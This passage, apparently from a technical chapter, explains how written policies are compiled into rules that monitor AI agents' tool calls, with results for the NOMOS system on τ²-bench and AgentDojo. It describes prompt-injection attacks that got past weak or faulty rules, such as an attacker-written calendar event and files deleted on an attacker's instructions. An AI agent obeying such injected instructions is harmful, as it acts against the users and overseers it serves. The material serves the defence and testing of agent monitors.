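A coverage check looks for sentences in the document that have no rule. Here it would report that the second sentence has none, and without that rule the monitor would allow call D. A faithfulness check, also known as an entailment check, tests whether each rule follows from its sentence. If the model had left out `not`, the rule would block payments to every registered supplier and allow payments to anyone else, and this check should catch the mistake.

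*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that FORGE's developers combine both checks with manual review. Neither check can correct a bad sentence in the policy. The rule above is faithful to the policy, but it accepts any registered account because the policy doesn't say whose account it must be.

Automated analysis looks for a different kind of mistake, rules that conflict with one another. Yu and colleagues note that FORGE can find contradictions, redundant rules and rules that a broader one already covers, and that the analyzer for Cedar, AWS's policy language, can find rules that have no effect. An analyzer would catch a rule for payments that are both under 500 euros and over 1,000, but not a cap of 9,000 euros that someone meant to be 900, because the rules would still be consistent. A person has to decide which conflicts are mistakes, since a `forbid` rule is often a deliberate exception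 to a `permit` rule.

Templates avoid some of this work. Hua and colleagues provide five, which require permission before destructive actions, limit an agent to an approved scope, restrict payments, restrict recipients, and cap the number or total of actions. A company fills in the tools, arguments and permitted values. This reduces the chance of a faulty condition, but the company can still enter the wrong values. The recipient template raised the false alarm about the hotel email because the list of permitted addresses was incomplete.

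### NOMOS and its failures

NOMOS, Yu and colleagues' system, turns a written policy into rules that a monitor can apply without a language model. It works in four steps:

1. Ordinary code splits the document into clauses.
2. A model proposes rules for each clause. It has to choose each rule's condition from a fixed list that a person has prepared. It does this five times.
3. Software compares every proposed rule with the tools' schemas, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and drops rules that appeared in only a minority of the five attempts.
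4. The software writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

Yu and colleagues compiled the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and counted the faults that the third step found.

| Fault in the proposed rule | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| It blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| It requires confirmation before merely reading data | 5 | 0 |
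| It uses an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool could ever satisfy its condition | 5 | 0 |
| It covers every tool, and the software can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Faulty rules, out of all those proposed | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

One retail clause tells agents to authenticate the customer first. The model turned it into a rule for every tool, including the two that look customers up, so no customer could have logged in. In a separate compilation without any of these checks, eight of 14 airline rules and three of five retail rules couldn't work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes.

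The finished sets had ten airline rules and five retail rules. With a small open model as the agent, the share of state-changing calls that broke the written policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail. Yu and colleagues checked for violations with separate hand-written rules rather than NOMOS's own. Task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6% for airline tasks and didn't change reliably for retail.

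The remaining errors show what comparing rules with tool schemas can't detect:

- Some clauses had no rule. Two missing clauses account for 21 of the 40 retail violations that got through.
- One rule was too broad. The airline's policy forbids changing basic economy flights but allows a cabin upgrade, and the rule blocked both. The hand-written rules made the same mistake, so comparing the two sets didn't reveal it. Yu and colleagues found it by having another model review the refusals.
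- One rule was too weak. A travel policy allowed calendar events only if the user had asked for that event, but the rule checked only whether the user had asked for some change. A user who had asked for an email to be sent therefore got an event that an attacker had written. Another compilation of the same policy produced a rule that would have blocked it.
- Two rules could be sound separately and still block each other's required tools. NOMOS checks each rule for this kind of deadlock, but not the whole set.

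NOMOS also searches the user's request for the names of files and recipients, which would have allowed the email to the user's wife. But in two attacked runs, this search let the agent delete files 1 and 2 on the attacker's instructions because the user's request happened to contain a numbered list.

AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote one page of policy for each setting, knowing what the attacks would target. The table shows the results with the same agent model.

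| Setting | Attack success, no rules | Attack success, NOMOS | Utility, no rules | Utility, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

Utility fell most in Slack because the rules allow only targets that the user named, and legitimate tasks there often use people, channels and web addresses that the agent discovers by reading. A company could deploy a policy like this and find that its agent refuses almost everything, even though every rule works as written.

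### Trials without enforcement

A company can find overly strict rules before enforcing them by running them in a log-only mode, such as Google's dry run. NOMOS instead replays its rules over recorded sessions from an agent that had no monitor. For each rule and tool, it measures how often the rule would have refused calls in sessions that ended successfully, and flags any rate of 90% or more.

The replay caught a serious mistake in a set of telecom rules. The policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is the only time a request makes sense. The rule passed every comparison with the tool schemas, but in the replay it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition blocked none of the 44 calls to the tool that reconnects a phone line, so Yu and colleagues kept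 it for that tool.

The replay flagged nothing in the airline rules, although one of them would have refused five of six bookings. Most of those refusals came from agents that made several changes after a single confirmation. A live agent could have asked again, but an old session can't show how an agent would have responded to a refusal. The replay also missed the rule against cabin upgrades.

A trial also has to run long enough to include rare but legitimate calls, such as quarterly tax payments, which a two-week trial could easily miss. If a call occurs in a share *p* of sessions, the probability that *n* sessions contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a call that occurs once in 200 sessions, a trial of 100 sessions would miss it 61% of the time, and one of 600 would miss it 5% of the time.

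Rules that are too weak are harder to find, because a rule that never refuses anything passes any trial on ordinary work. In one compilation for AgentDojo's workspace setting, a rule against unknown recipients checked for an argument named `recipient`, but the email tool's argument was named `recipients`, so the rule never blocked an email. Five of the six pairings of rules and tools in that set had similar faults. Attacks succeeded in 7.7% of cases with these rules and 7.3% with no rules.

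Yu and colleagues added an automatic check for mismatched arguments, and none of the workspace attacks succeeded with the next compilation. Companies should also run deliberate attacks such as call B during a trial. These should run on test accounts because a log-only monitor won't stop them.

### When a simple policy is safer

A policy that uses more information has more entries that could be wrong. If each entry had a 1% chance of containing a mistake, and the mistakes were independent, a list of 50 tool names would have a 39% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A set of 300 effect attributes would have a 95% chance. Many of these mistakes would only block useful work, but a person would have to understand the policy to know which ones did more harm.

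Adding a rule that only denies calls can't make a policy allow more than it did before. The risk is that a company will rely on the new rule and relax an older one.

Suppose Ana's company lets the assistant email only its own staff. The rule blocks call B, and anyone in the finance department can predict what the monitor will do. But it also stops the assistant from emailing Bolt, so the company replaces it with a richer rule that allows email to anyone unless the message depends on a confidential document. The new rule also blocks call B, as long as the contract is labeled correctly. If a colleague saves a copy in an unlabeled folder, the assistant can send that copy to the attacker, which the old rule would have prevented.

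The company could instead keep the limit on recipients and add Bolt's address as an exception. The assistant would be less useful, because someone would have to add each new supplier by hand. But a mislabeled contract could reach only the company's staff and Bolt, and the person responsible for the policy could check the whole list of addresses by reading it.
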